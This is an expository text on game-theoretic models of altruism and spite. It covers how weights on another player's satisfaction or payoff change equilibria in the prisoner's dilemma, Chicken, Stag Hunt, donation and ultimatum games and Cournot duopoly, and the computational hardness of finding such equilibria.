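If Ann wants Bob to be happy, everything that makes him happy should matter to her, including his concern for her. In an example from Simon and colleagues, two altruistic people go out to dinner. Each may care about how much the other enjoys the food, or about how satisfied the other is with the whole evening, which depends partly on how well the first person is doing.

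Let a be the weight that Ann puts on Bob's satisfaction, and b the weight he puts on hers. Then

U_A = m_A + a × U_B

U_B = m_B + b × U_A

Putting the second equation into the first gives U_A = m_A + a × m_B + ab × U_A, and therefore

U_A = (m_A + a × m_B)/(1 − ab)

Suppose a and b are both 1/2 and Ann finds a dollar. Her satisfaction rises by 1, which raises Bob's by 1/2, which raises hers by another 1/4, and so on. The increases shrink, and in the end she has gained 4/3 and he has gained 2/3.

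As long as ab is below 1, the divisor is positive, so it doesn't affect which outcome Ann prefers. She chooses exactly as if she put a weight of a on Bob's material payoff. His love for her makes her gains and losses feel larger, but it doesn't change what she is willing to give up for him. In a two-player game, an observer who sees only her choices can't tell whether she cares about what Bob gets or about how satisfied he is.

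Jamison seems to find the opposite. In his prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0 and mutual defection gives each −6, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −9. Each player divides a total weight of 1 between their own payoff and the other player's satisfaction. A player cooperates with a selfish opponent if she gives his satisfaction a weight of more than 1/4, but she has to give it more than 2/5 if he is an altruist who divides his own weight equally. Jamison explains that defection hurts an altruist less because the defector's gain consoles him. But the difference between the two thresholds depends on the scale. Jamison's altruist gets only half a unit of satisfaction directly from each unit of his own payoff, so harming him reduces his satisfaction less, even before any consolation. If everyone's own payoff has a weight of 1, as in the equations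 above, defection is worth (3 − 9a)/(1 − ab) more to Ann than cooperation. Bob is still consoled by her gain if he cares about her, but she defects if a is below 1/3 and cooperates if it is above, whatever he feels about her.

David Bell and Ralph Keeney objected in 2009 that caring about another person's satisfaction counts some of it twice. Ann enjoys her dinner, then enjoys Bob's enjoyment of her enjoyment, and so on forever. Simon and colleagues answer that nobody has to work through this sequence, because the two equations have a single solution. They also show that two people who care about each other's satisfaction can still disagree. If each puts weight 1/2 on their own enjoyment and 1/2 on the other's satisfaction, each ends up with weight 2/3 on their own enjoyment and 1/3 on the other's enjoyment, so they may still prefer different restaurants.

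Their reply works only if the weights are not too large. Suppose a and b are both 2. If Ann gets one more dollar, her satisfaction rises by 1, Bob's by 2, hers by another 4 and his by another 8, without limit. Yet the equations still have a solution, because 1 − ab is −3:

U_A = −(m_A + 2 × m_B)/3

According to this formula, two people who love each other intensely would both prefer to have less. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) call this "an absurd solution" and trace the problem to work by David Pearce in 1983. Jamison avoids the problem by defining satisfaction as the value that the step-by-step adjustments approach. If they approach no value, he does not accept the solution.

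When ab is exactly 1, there may be no solution. If Ann and Bob each have a material payoff of 1 and put a weight of 1 on the other's satisfaction, each would have to be one unit more satisfied than the other, which is impossible. Two of Li's cooperative players can therefore care fully about each other's material payoffs, but not about each other's satisfaction. One player's weight can be greater than 1 if the other's is small enough. For example, a parent can put a weight of 1.5 on a child's satisfaction if the child's weight on the parent's is between 0 and 2/3.

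Hatred can cause the same reversal. If a and b are both −2, their product is again 4, and in the solution each enemy wants to enrich the other. If a is 2 and b is −2, the product is −4, so the divisor is 5 and the signs in the solution look sensible. But the adjustments still grow without limit, now alternating between increases and decreases in happiness. They settle down only if ab lies between −1 and 1.

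Curved formulas can have several solutions. In an example that Ray and Vohra take from Jorge Vásquez and Marek Weretka, each person's satisfaction is the square root of the other's, so both can be at 0 or both at 1. This may fairly describe a couple who could be happy or miserable in the same circumstances, but it gives the analyst two numbers for the same cell of the payoff table.

All of this assumes that Ann accepts Bob's own view of what is good for him. Simon and colleagues call concern paternalistic when it ignores the other person's preferences, as when a father wants his daughter to eat vegetables she hates. Their additive formulas also require Ann and Bob to use the same measure of Bob's welfare, which means agreeing on which improvements are equally large. If Bob thinks moving from a small flat to a medium one is as big an improvement as moving from the medium one to a large one,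 Ann has to think so too.

Whether a couple should buy a car can depend on whether each cares about the other's overall welfare or only about the other having a safe car. Suppose the car costs $10,000, and each would pay $4,000 for their own use of it and $2,000 for the other's, for a total of $12,000. If each cares about the other's overall welfare, they shouldn't buy it, because together they would pay $10,000 for $8,000 worth of use. A husband who counts his wife's enjoyment of the car must also count the money she spends on it. If he cares only that she has a safe car, and not about what she pays, his $2,000 is a separate benefit, and the car may be worth buying.

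### Concern that passes from person to person

With three people, caring about satisfaction can lead to different choices from caring about material payoffs. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 1/2 on Bob's satisfaction, Bob puts 1/2 on Carol's, and nobody has any other concern. Carol's satisfaction is m_C and Bob's is m_B + 1/2 × m_C, so Ann's is

U_A = m_A + 1/2 × m_B + 1/4 × m_C

Suppose Ann puts a weight of 1/2 on Bob's overall utility, and Bob puts a weight of 1/2 on Carol's material payoff. Ann's weight on Carol's payoff is then 1/4, so she will give up as much as 25 cents for Carol to get a dollar, even if they have never met. If Bob's weight on Carol were −1/2, Ann's would be −1/4, and she would pay to harm Carol. If Ann also disliked Bob, with a weight of −1/2, she would favour Carol again. If Ann cares only about Bob's material payoff, her weight on Carol is zero in all these cases. An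 experimenter could therefore distinguish the two kinds of concern by telling Ann how Bob feels about Carol and then offering her a chance to help Carol.

For any number of people, let A be a table of weights with one row and one column per person, where each row lists one person's weights on the others' satisfaction and the diagonal is zero. In matrix notation, with I for the identity matrix,

U = m + AU, so U = (I − A)⁻¹m = m + Am + A²m + A³m + …

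The term Am represents concern for people a player cares about directly, A²m represents concern that passes through one other person, and so on. The series converges for every m if all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value. A simpler test is to add up the absolute values of each player's weights on the others. If every total is below 1, the series converges, though it may also converge when some totals are 1 or more.

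*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies when utilities that depend on one another give each person a single, well-defined ranking of allocations. Bergstrom shows that the well-behaved systems correspond to dominant-diagonal matrices. When no one puts a negative weight on another's utility, the condition is the one economists use for industries that supply each other. If making steel takes coal and making coal takes steel, the economy can have steel left over only if producing a ton of steel uses up less than a ton of steel, directly and indirectly.

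The condition becomes stricter as a group grows. If everyone puts a weight of 0.2 on each other person's satisfaction, a group of two is well within the limit, but a group of ten exceeds it because each person's weights add up to 1.8. With equal positive weights, the limit for ten people is 1/9. Weights on material payoffs have no such limit, because nobody's material payoff depends on anyone else's.

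Bergstrom also extends the theory to endless sequences of people, such as the generations of a family. In one model he examines, by Miles Kimball, each generation cares about the satisfaction of its parents and of its children. If both weights are 0.4, then relative to its own consumption, each generation puts a weight of 1/2 on its children's consumption, 1/4 on its grandchildren's and 1/8 on its great-grandchildren's, and the same for its ancestors. The weight on children's consumption is higher than 0.4 because the children also care about the grandchildren's satisfaction, which in turn depends on the children's.

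In each of these well-behaved cases, the solution is again a weighted sum of material payoffs. In 1981, Paul Samuelson considered a similar sequence, in which people care about one another's private utility, then about the utility that includes this concern, and so on. According to Ray and Vohra, he did not follow it to the end because, if it converges, everyone's utility depends on all the private utilities anyway. To analyse a known game, the modeller can start from the final weights. The modeller needs the equations for satisfaction to explain where those weights come from, or to work out how Ann's weight on Carol would change if Bob and Carol fell out.

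Ray and Vohra examine games in which other people's actions affect a player only through those people's satisfaction. Suppose two neighbours each work in their own garden, and each puts a weight of −1/2 on the other's satisfaction. Neither can affect the other's harvest, so each does best by growing as much as possible. If both harvests were smaller, each neighbour would be better off only if the other's harvest fell by more than twice as much as their own. This can't be true for both, so their equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one better off without making the other worse off. Ray and Vohra prove that this holds for every equilibrium of such games, with any mixture of love and hate, if each player's satisfaction changes smoothly with other people's satisfaction and the equations linking them are well behaved for the whole group and every part of it.

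The prisoner's dilemma is a different kind of game, because Bob's defection takes points directly from Ann, however satisfied he is with the result. The game can be rewritten in Ray and Vohra's form, but only with badly behaved equations or with satisfaction that jumps abruptly. Whether mutual concern overcomes the material conflict depends on the size of the weights.

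## How attitudes change the prisoner's dilemma and other two-player games

If Ann and Bob know their own and each other's weights exactly, the payoff table determines how much they must care about each other to escape a prisoner's dilemma. Real players rarely know these weights exactly.

### The prisoner's dilemma with equal weights

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma with 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, each player's payoff becomes her own points plus w times the other's. If both cooperate, each gets 3 + 3w. If only one defects, the defector still gets 5, since the other player has 0 points, and the cooperator gets 5w. If both defect, each gets 1 + w.

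| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3 + 3w, 3 + 3w | 5w, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 5w | 1 + w, 1 + w |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 + 3w from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so she cooperates when w is at least 2/3. If Bob defects, she gets 5w from cooperating and 1 + w from defecting, so she cooperates when w is at least 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant when w is at least 2/3. Defection is dominant when w is at most 1/4, which includes indifference to Bob (w = 0) and every degree of spite (w < 0). Li derives the same two thresholds.

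Ann needs less goodwill to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector lowers her score by only 1 point and raises Bob's from 1 to 5, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers her score by 2 points and raises his from 0 to 3. Because her goodwill is a fixed weight on Bob's score, the amount she needs depends only on these changes, not on whether he deserves the help.

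Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. With a weight of 1/2, the table becomes:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is the game of Chicken, also known as Snowdrift. In the usual story, two drivers speed towards each other. Each would most like to drive on while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each of them one player cooperates and the other defects. As *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* points out, one player exploiting the other is an equilibrium in Chicken but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ann is the lone cooperator, switching to defection would lower her transformed payoff from 2.5 to 1.5, so she keeps cooperating.

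Nothing in the table determines which of them will be the defector. There is also a mixed equilibrium that treats them alike. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability q. Ann is willing to randomize only if both of her choices are worth the same to her:

q(3 + 3w) + (1 − q)5w = 5q + (1 − q)(1 + w)

Collecting terms gives 4w − 1 = q(1 + w), and so

q = (4w − 1)/(w + 1)

The probability that each player cooperates is 0 at a weight of 1/4 and rises smoothly to 1 at a weight of 2/3. At a weight of 1/2, each player cooperates with probability 2/3, so both cooperate with probability 4/9, exactly one does with probability 4/9, and both defect with probability 1/9.

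### When one player cares more

If Ann's weight on Bob is 1/2 and his on her is 0, Bob defects whatever she does. Ann knows this and cooperates, which gives her 0 points and him 5. She values that outcome at 2.5, whereas defecting would give them 1 point each, which she values at 1.5. Cooperation is her best response only because Bob is certain to defect. If he were certain to cooperate, she would defect, so Li is wrong to call cooperation "dominant" for a player in her position.

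Ann can end up with nothing even if Bob cares about her. If her weight is 0.9 and his is 1/2, she cooperates whatever he does, and he defects because he values that outcome at 5 and mutual cooperation at 4.5. Ann's choice makes sense by her own standards, since she would rather see Bob get 5 points and herself 0 than have both of them get 1. Whenever the two weights fall in different ranges, the player who cares more gets 0 points. Mutual cooperation is certain only if both weights are above 2/3.

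If both weights are in the middle range but differ, each player's probability of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium depends on the other player's weight, not their own. This is because Ann's probability has to keep Bob indifferent between his two choices, and vice versa. With weights of 0.3 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob, Ann cooperates about 88 percent of the time and Bob about 15 percent, even though he cares twice as much. Hashidate gives the formula for general payoffs, which includes the opponent's weight. But his proposition also implies that a player cooperates for certain whenever the opponent's weight is high enough. That can't be right, because a selfish player defects whatever the opponent's weight.

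In other games, a caring player can gain from being known to care. Fasoulakis, Bakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *On Altruism and Spite in Bimatrix Games*, give this example, where only the column player has a dominant strategy:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players are selfish, the column player chooses right, so the row player chooses bottom, and each gets 1. If the column player has a weight of 1 on the row player, left is dominant for him. A selfish row player then chooses top, and they get 4 and 2. The row player must know or have learned the column player's weight, because top is worse than bottom against right. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's goodwill can't change a selfish Bob's behaviour, because he defects whatever he expects her to do.

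### Thresholds for any payoffs

Game theorists label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects alone, R (reward) to each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) to each when both defect, and S (the "sucker's payoff") to a player who cooperates alone. A prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S.

Against a cooperator, cooperation is worth R + wR to a player and defection is worth T + wS. Against a defector, cooperation is worth S + wT and defection P + wP. She therefore cooperates with a cooperator if

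w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

and with a defector if

w ≥ (P − S)/(T − P)

Each threshold is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff the other player gains from it. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds are again 2/3 and 1/4.

With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the two thresholds change places. Cooperating with a cooperator now costs 1 point and gives the other player 4, so it takes a weight of 1/4. Cooperating with a defector costs 2 points and gives him 3, which takes a weight of 2/3. Between these weights, each player wants to do the same as the other. At a weight of 1/2 the transformed game is:

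| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 6, 6 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. At a weight of w, Ann cooperates only if she thinks the probability that Bob will cooperate is at least (2 − 3w)/(1 + w). This threshold falls from 1 at a weight of 1/4 to 1/3 at 1/2 and 0 at 2/3. If both cooperate with exactly this probability, they are in a mixed equilibrium, but it is unstable because Ann cooperates for certain if she thinks Bob is even slightly more likely to cooperate.

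*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* gives a simple test for which game appears in the middle range. It uses the other scale for weights, on which a player's own payoff counts for 1 − δ and the other player's for δ. The thresholds are then (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S), which have the same denominator, so only T − R and P − S need to be compared. The middle range is Chicken if T + S is greater than R + P, and a Stag Hunt if it is smaller. It is therefore Chicken for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the sums are 5 and 4, and a Stag Hunt for the payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0, where they are 5 and 6.

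A player with a middling weight is a "conditional cooperator" in a Stag Hunt, because she cooperates only with people who will cooperate with her. In Chicken she is a "conditional defector", who cooperates with the selfish and defects on altruists. The same weight can therefore lead to very different behaviour in two prisoner's dilemmas:

| Weights of the two players | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 5, 4, 2, 0 |
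|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/4 | both defect | both defect |
| One below 1/4, one between | only the more caring player cooperates | both defect |
| One below 1/4, one above 2/3 | only the more caring player cooperates | only the more caring player cooperates |
| Both between 1/4 and 2/3 | one cooperates, or both randomize | both cooperate, both defect, or both randomize |
| One between, one above 2/3 | only the more caring player cooperates | both cooperate |
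| Both above 2/3 | both cooperate | both cooperate |

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, a player who gives moderate weight to the other player's payoff will defect against a selfish opponent, which protects them from being exploited. The same player will cooperate with an opponent who cares a great deal about them.

*On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009) describes similar routes out of the dilemma when something other than attitudes, such as a tax on defection, changes the payoffs. One route leads to a Stag Hunt, where a population may still end up with everyone defecting. Another leads to Chicken, where cooperation can increase gradually. The third leads directly to the harmony game, where cooperation is dominant. If two players give each other's payoffs equal weight and that weight rises from zero, the game becomes Chicken or a Stag Hunt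 before it becomes harmony, unless cooperation becomes the better reply to both cooperation and defection at the same weight.

An experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, cited by Hashidate, shows how hard it is to infer weights from cooperation rates. They kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1, and raised R from 3 to 6 in steps of one. The share of subjects who cooperated rose from 23 to 34, 51 and 60 percent. This rise is expected, because the weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator falls from 2 to 1, 1/2 and 1/5 across these games. But the weight needed to cooperate with a defector is 1/5 in all four. When R was 3, the subjects who cooperated may have cared more than twice as much about their partners as about themselves, or they may have cared moderately and expected their partners to defect.

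The thresholds also depend on the formula for concern. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses logarithms of payoffs, so its thresholds are ratios of logarithms. For example, a player in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1 might maximize log m_i + w × log m_j, where m_i is her own payoff and m_j is the other player's. She cooperates with a cooperator if w is at least (log 6 − log 4)/(log 4 − log 1), or about 0.29. With the linear formula m_i + w × m_j, she would need a weight of at least 2/3. The threshold is lower with logarithms because they make the other player's loss from 4 to 1 count for more relative to her own gain from 4 to 6.

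### Games that start as Chicken or a Stag Hunt

The two thresholds also apply when the material game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. In a Chicken game where T is 5, R is 4, S is 1 and P is 0, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is 1/3, so two players with weights above this both cooperate. The threshold for cooperating with a defector is −1/5. A selfish player gives way to a defector, but a player with a weight of −1/2 would rather crash, because giving way earns her only 1 point and gives her opponent 5.

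If she gets 1 point and he gets 5, the outcome is worth 1 − 5/2 = −1.5 to her, whereas a crash is worth 0. When both players value outcomes this way, defection is dominant and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Spite can also rule out mutual cooperation in a Stag Hunt. If R is 4, T is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, two selfish players can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If each puts a weight below −1/4 on the other's payoff, each would defect even against a player certain to cooperate, giving up 1 point to deprive that player of 4. If the weights are above 1/2, each would cooperate even with a player certain to defect, so only mutual cooperation remains.

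### The donation game and Hamilton's rule

In the donation game, each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, which is larger than c. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with John and Bill, who each have a factor in their blood that the other lacks. If both donate, each gets b − c. If only John donates, he gets −c and Bill gets b. If neither donates, both get 0.

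Here T is b, R is b − c, P is 0 and S is −c. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, so both thresholds equal c/b and there is no middle range. A player donates if her weight is above c/b and refuses if it is below, whatever she expects the other to do.

If the weight w is the genetic relatedness r of two animals, the condition w > c/b becomes rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so natural selection favours help between them if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c.

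Hamilton's rule is less reliable when costs and benefits depend on what the other animal does, as they do in most prisoner's dilemmas. Garay, Varga and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*, model siblings who inherit cooperation or defection through a single gene, and whose payoffs are their chances of survival. In the donation game, Hamilton's rule is enough to predict whether cooperators or defectors take over. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the two types may coexist, or either may take over depending on which was more common at the start. The result also depends on whether the gene for cooperation is recessive, so that only animals with two copies cooperate, or dominant, so that one copy is enough.

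Three conditions for a population of cooperators to resist a rare gene for defection show the difference:

- Cooperation recessive: 2R > T + P
- Cooperation dominant: 5R > 3T + P + S
- A fixed weight of 1/2: 3R > 2T + S

The first two come from Garay and colleagues, and the third is the threshold (T − R)/(R − S) with a weight of 1/2. Comparing survival chances explains the first. When cooperation is recessive, one copy of the rare gene makes its carrier defect. The carrier usually has one parent with the gene, so about half of its siblings defect too. Its chance of survival therefore averages (T + P)/2, compared with R for a cooperator in a family without the gene.

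In the donation game, all three conditions reduce to b > 2c. But if the survival chances T, R, P and S are 80, 50, 10 and 5 percent, cooperators resist the rare gene when cooperation is recessive but not when it is dominant. The fixed-weight condition predicts that they won't resist it in either case. Using relatedness as the weight is exact in the donation game, but elsewhere it is an approximation that leaves out how the behaviour is inherited.

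### What a responder will accept

In the ultimatum game, attitudes matter mainly through the responder. Let the pie be worth 1, and suppose the proposer offers a share s. A responder with weight w gets s + w(1 − s) from accepting and 0 from refusing. If w is below 1, she accepts when

s > −w/(1 − w)

A responder who is indifferent to the proposer, or likes him, accepts any positive share. One with a weight of −0.5 demands more than a third, one with a weight of −1 more than half, and one with a weight of −2 more than two-thirds. Li states this condition for an infinitely repeated game in which the players learn each other's weights through offers and refusals, but it also applies to a single round if the weights are known.

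The same inequality gives an upper limit on the weight of someone who refuses an offer. If she turns down 30 percent, her weight is at most −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. Levine's players never refuse an even split, because their weights stay above −1. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse players never refuse one either, because they have no reason to punish someone for getting as much as they do.

The proposer's goodwill doesn't change his offer as long as his weight v on the other player is below 1. As in the dictator game, he does worse the more he gives away, so he offers the smallest share that the responder will accept. A proposer with a weight of 0.9 therefore makes the same offer as a selfish one. In this model, such a proposer makes a generous offer only because a responder with ill will would reject a smaller one.

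If the proposer is spiteful as well as the responder, there may be no split that both accept. When both weights are negative, the responder must get more than |w| times the proposer's share, and the proposer more than |v| times the responder's. Both conditions can be met only if the product of the weights is below 1. With weights of −0.5, the product is 0.25, and the players can agree on any split that gives the responder between one-third and two-thirds of the money. With weights of −2, each player demands more than two-thirds, so they can't agree and neither gets any money.

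### Conflict and common interest

Ann's transformed payoff can be written in a way that separates what she and Bob want jointly from what they fight over. Fasoulakis and colleagues show that, if both players have the same weight w, each player's transformed payoff equals

(1 − w) × (m_i − m_j)/2 + (1 + w) × (m_i + m_j)/2

The first part is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The second is a common-payoff game, where both players always get the same payoff. When w is 0, the players are selfish and the two parts count equally. Only the zero-sum part remains when w is −1, and only the common-payoff part when w is 1. When w is greater than 1, the zero-sum part returns with its sign reversed, so each player wants the other to win it.

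For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann's payoffs in the two parts are:

| Outcome | Zero-sum part | Common-payoff part |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 3 |
| Only Ann cooperates | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only Ann defects | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 1 |

In the zero-sum part, Ann gains 2.5 by defecting, whatever Bob does. In the common-payoff part, she gains 0.5 by cooperating if Bob cooperates and 1.5 if he defects. The thresholds are the weights w at which the gain from defecting, multiplied by 1 − w, equals the gain from cooperating, multiplied by 1 + w. If Bob cooperates, (1 − w) × 2.5 = (1 + w) × 0.5, so the threshold is 2/3. If he defects, (1 − w) × 2.5 = (1 + w) × 1.5, so the threshold is 1/4.

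This also explains why some prisoner's dilemmas turn into Chicken and others into a Stag Hunt. The temptation in the zero-sum part is always the same, so the difference comes from the common interest. If one cooperator achieves most of what two would, a second adds too little to justify the sacrifice, and the game in the middle range is Chicken. If a lone cooperator achieves little, each player wants to cooperate only when the other does, and the game there is a Stag Hunt.

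The decomposition requires equal weights. When one player has weight w and the other has weight −w, Fasoulakis and colleagues instead get a mixture of the original game and one where the first player maximizes the sum of the payoffs and the second maximizes his own payoff minus the first player's.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A person can find the equilibria of a two-player game by hand if each player has two strategies, but even a computer may struggle if each has hundreds. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes, offers no efficient algorithm for finding one. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

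They use a class of problems called PPAD, short for "Polynomial Parity Arguments on Directed graphs", to describe the difficulty. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes these as problems where a parity or fixed-point argument guarantees a solution but nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A simple example is a huge building with one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. If a room has a way out but no way in, the path that starts there must end in some other room. Finding that room may mean walking through an enormous number of others.

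A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. An efficient algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give efficient algorithms for every problem in the class. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with selfish players is PPAD-complete.

Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-complete for any two weights strictly between −1 and 1 that the players place on each other's payoffs, whether or not the weights are equal. The problem is easy at both extremes. If both weights are 1, the cell with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium, and a computer can find it by checking every cell. If both are −1, the game is zero-sum, and linear programming, a standard method, solves it.

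Their proof starts from an arbitrary game between selfish players, where Ann gets A and Bob gets B in each cell. For weights a and b, they construct a new game where Ann's material payoff is A − aB and Bob's is B − bA. Ann's transformed payoff in the new game is

A − aB + a(B − bA) = (1 − ab)A

and Bob's is (1 − ab)B. Since 1 − ab is positive, the new game with concern has the same equilibria as the old game without it. An efficient algorithm for players with these weights would therefore solve every game between selfish players. Fasoulakis and colleagues leave open the case where one weight is 1 and the other −1, but the same construction works there, because 1 − ab is then 2.

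The theorem is about the hardest games, and many particular games are easy. Fasoulakis and colleagues ran a search algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and it found near-perfect equilibria for every combination of weights they tried. They suggest studying which games have this property. One reason this game has it is that both thresholds equal 1/2, so each player has a dominant strategy at any weight. The thresholds are equal because the game is a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, plus one point for each player.

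For harder games, computer scientists look for approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain more than ε by changing only her own. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Dongchen Li and Hanyu Li, 2026) gives the best efficient algorithm for two-player games in general. It guarantees an ε of about 0.31, while the previous record was 1/3. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex, which proposed the algorithm and developed the proof.

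Strong goodwill or spite allows a better guarantee. If both players have the same positive weight w, the cell with the highest total payoff is a (1 − w)-approximate equilibrium. When Ann can gain x points by leaving this cell, Bob must lose at least x, or the total would rise. Her transformed payoff therefore rises by at most x − wx, which is no more than 1 − w. Finding the cell only requires adding up payoffs, and this guarantee is better than Li and Li's when w is above about 0.69.

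If both players put the same negative weight w on each other's payoff, they can play an equilibrium of the zero-sum game where each maximizes only the difference between their own payoff and the other's. Each player's transformed payoff is that difference plus (1 + w) times the other's payoff. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who changes strategy alone can't improve the difference and can raise the remaining term by at most 1 + w. With weights of −0.9, neither player can gain more than 0.1.

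These guarantees cover the worst possible game, and the actual error is often smaller. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, divided by 5 so that the highest is 1, two players with weights of 1/2 could each gain only 0.1 by abandoning mutual cooperation, compared with the guaranteed limit of 0.5.

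## When more altruism makes players worse off

A player whose weight on the others' payoffs is between 0 and 1 makes a sacrifice only when the others gain more from it than she loses. The sacrifice would therefore raise the social payoff if nobody else changed strategy. But the others may respond, and their response can lower the social payoff by more than the sacrifice raised it. Altruism can also keep players in an outcome they would all like to leave, because whoever leaves first would hurt the rest.

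### Two ways for goodwill to backfire

Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, uses a simple model to show that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish players don't have. Corts also shows that players who care about each other, but more about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than selfish players even when coordination isn't a problem.

To see how altruism creates a coordination problem, suppose Ann and Bob work together and each decides whether to switch to a new computer program:

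| | Bob switches | Bob stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann switches** | 6, 6 | 5, 1 |
| **Ann stays** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

If Ann and Bob are both selfish, both switch, since switching earns a player 6 instead of 1 when the other switches and 5 instead of 4 when the other stays. Now suppose each also values the other's payoff, with weight w. If Bob stays, switching is worth 5 + w to Ann and staying is worth 4 + 4w. She therefore stays when w is above 1/3, because switching would leave Bob with 1 instead of 4. The same holds for Bob if Ann stays. Both switching is still an equilibrium, but both staying is now one too, and it gives each player 4 instead of 6.

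The other problem needs a game where one player's kindness gives the other an opportunity. Here Ann chooses the row and Bob the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 7 | 0, 11 |

If both players are selfish, Ann chooses top whatever Bob does, and Bob then chooses left, for a total payoff of 12. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/2, Ann chooses bottom whatever Bob does. By doing so, she loses 1 and he gains 3 if he chooses left, and she loses 3 and he gains 8 if he chooses right. But once she has chosen bottom, Bob gains 4 by choosing right instead of left, while Ann loses 7. He counts her loss as only 3.5, so he chooses right. Ann ends up with 0 and Bob with 11, for a lower total than if they had been selfish.

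More altruism would solve this. If both weights are above 4/7, Bob chooses left and the total is 14. So as the players' common weight rises, the total starts at 12, is down to 11 between 3/8 and 4/7, and then jumps to 14. (Between 1/3 and 3/8, the only equilibrium is mixed.)

When both weights are 1, each player counts the other's payoff as much as their own, and the outcome with the highest total payoff is always an equilibrium. The players are certain to reach that outcome if the transformed game has no other equilibrium. In the game with the computer programs, weights of 1 don't guarantee that outcome, because both staying is still an equilibrium.

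### Two firms and a tipping point

Milchtaich mainly studies symmetric games in which all players give one another the same weight. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone gets the same payoff, so if the social payoff falls, every player loses.

One of his examples is a Cournot duopoly, where two firms make the same product at no cost, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. With simple demand, altruism raises both firms' profits, as expected. If the price is 12 minus total output, two selfish firms each produce 4 units and earn 16. If each firm's owners put a weight of w on the other firm's profit, each firm produces 12/(3 + w), because its owners now care that extra output lowers the other firm's revenue. Each firm earns about 17.6 when w is 1/2, and 18 when w is 1 and the two act as a single monopolist. Their customers pay more, but the social payoff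 here includes only the firms.

Mutual spite lowers both firms' profits, but a firm can gain by being the only spiteful one. With the same demand, a firm with a weight of −1/2 earns about 17.6 against a selfish rival, which earns about 11.8. If both firms have that weight, each earns about 11.5.

Milchtaich proves that altruism can't lower the profits of two identical firms if each extra unit of total output adds less to their combined revenue than the unit before. To show what can happen otherwise, he uses a demand curve where the price at total output Q is

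[(Q + 0.4) × ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2)

Now there are two equilibria, one with low output and one with high output. Solving for them at weights of 0 and 0.05 gives, for each firm:

| Weight | Low equilibrium: output | Low equilibrium: profit | High equilibrium: output | High equilibrium: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.16 | 3.9 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 13.4 | 0.015 |

A little altruism raises profits at the low-output equilibrium and lowers them at the high-output one. Yet at both equilibria, it makes each firm want to produce less for any given output of its rival.

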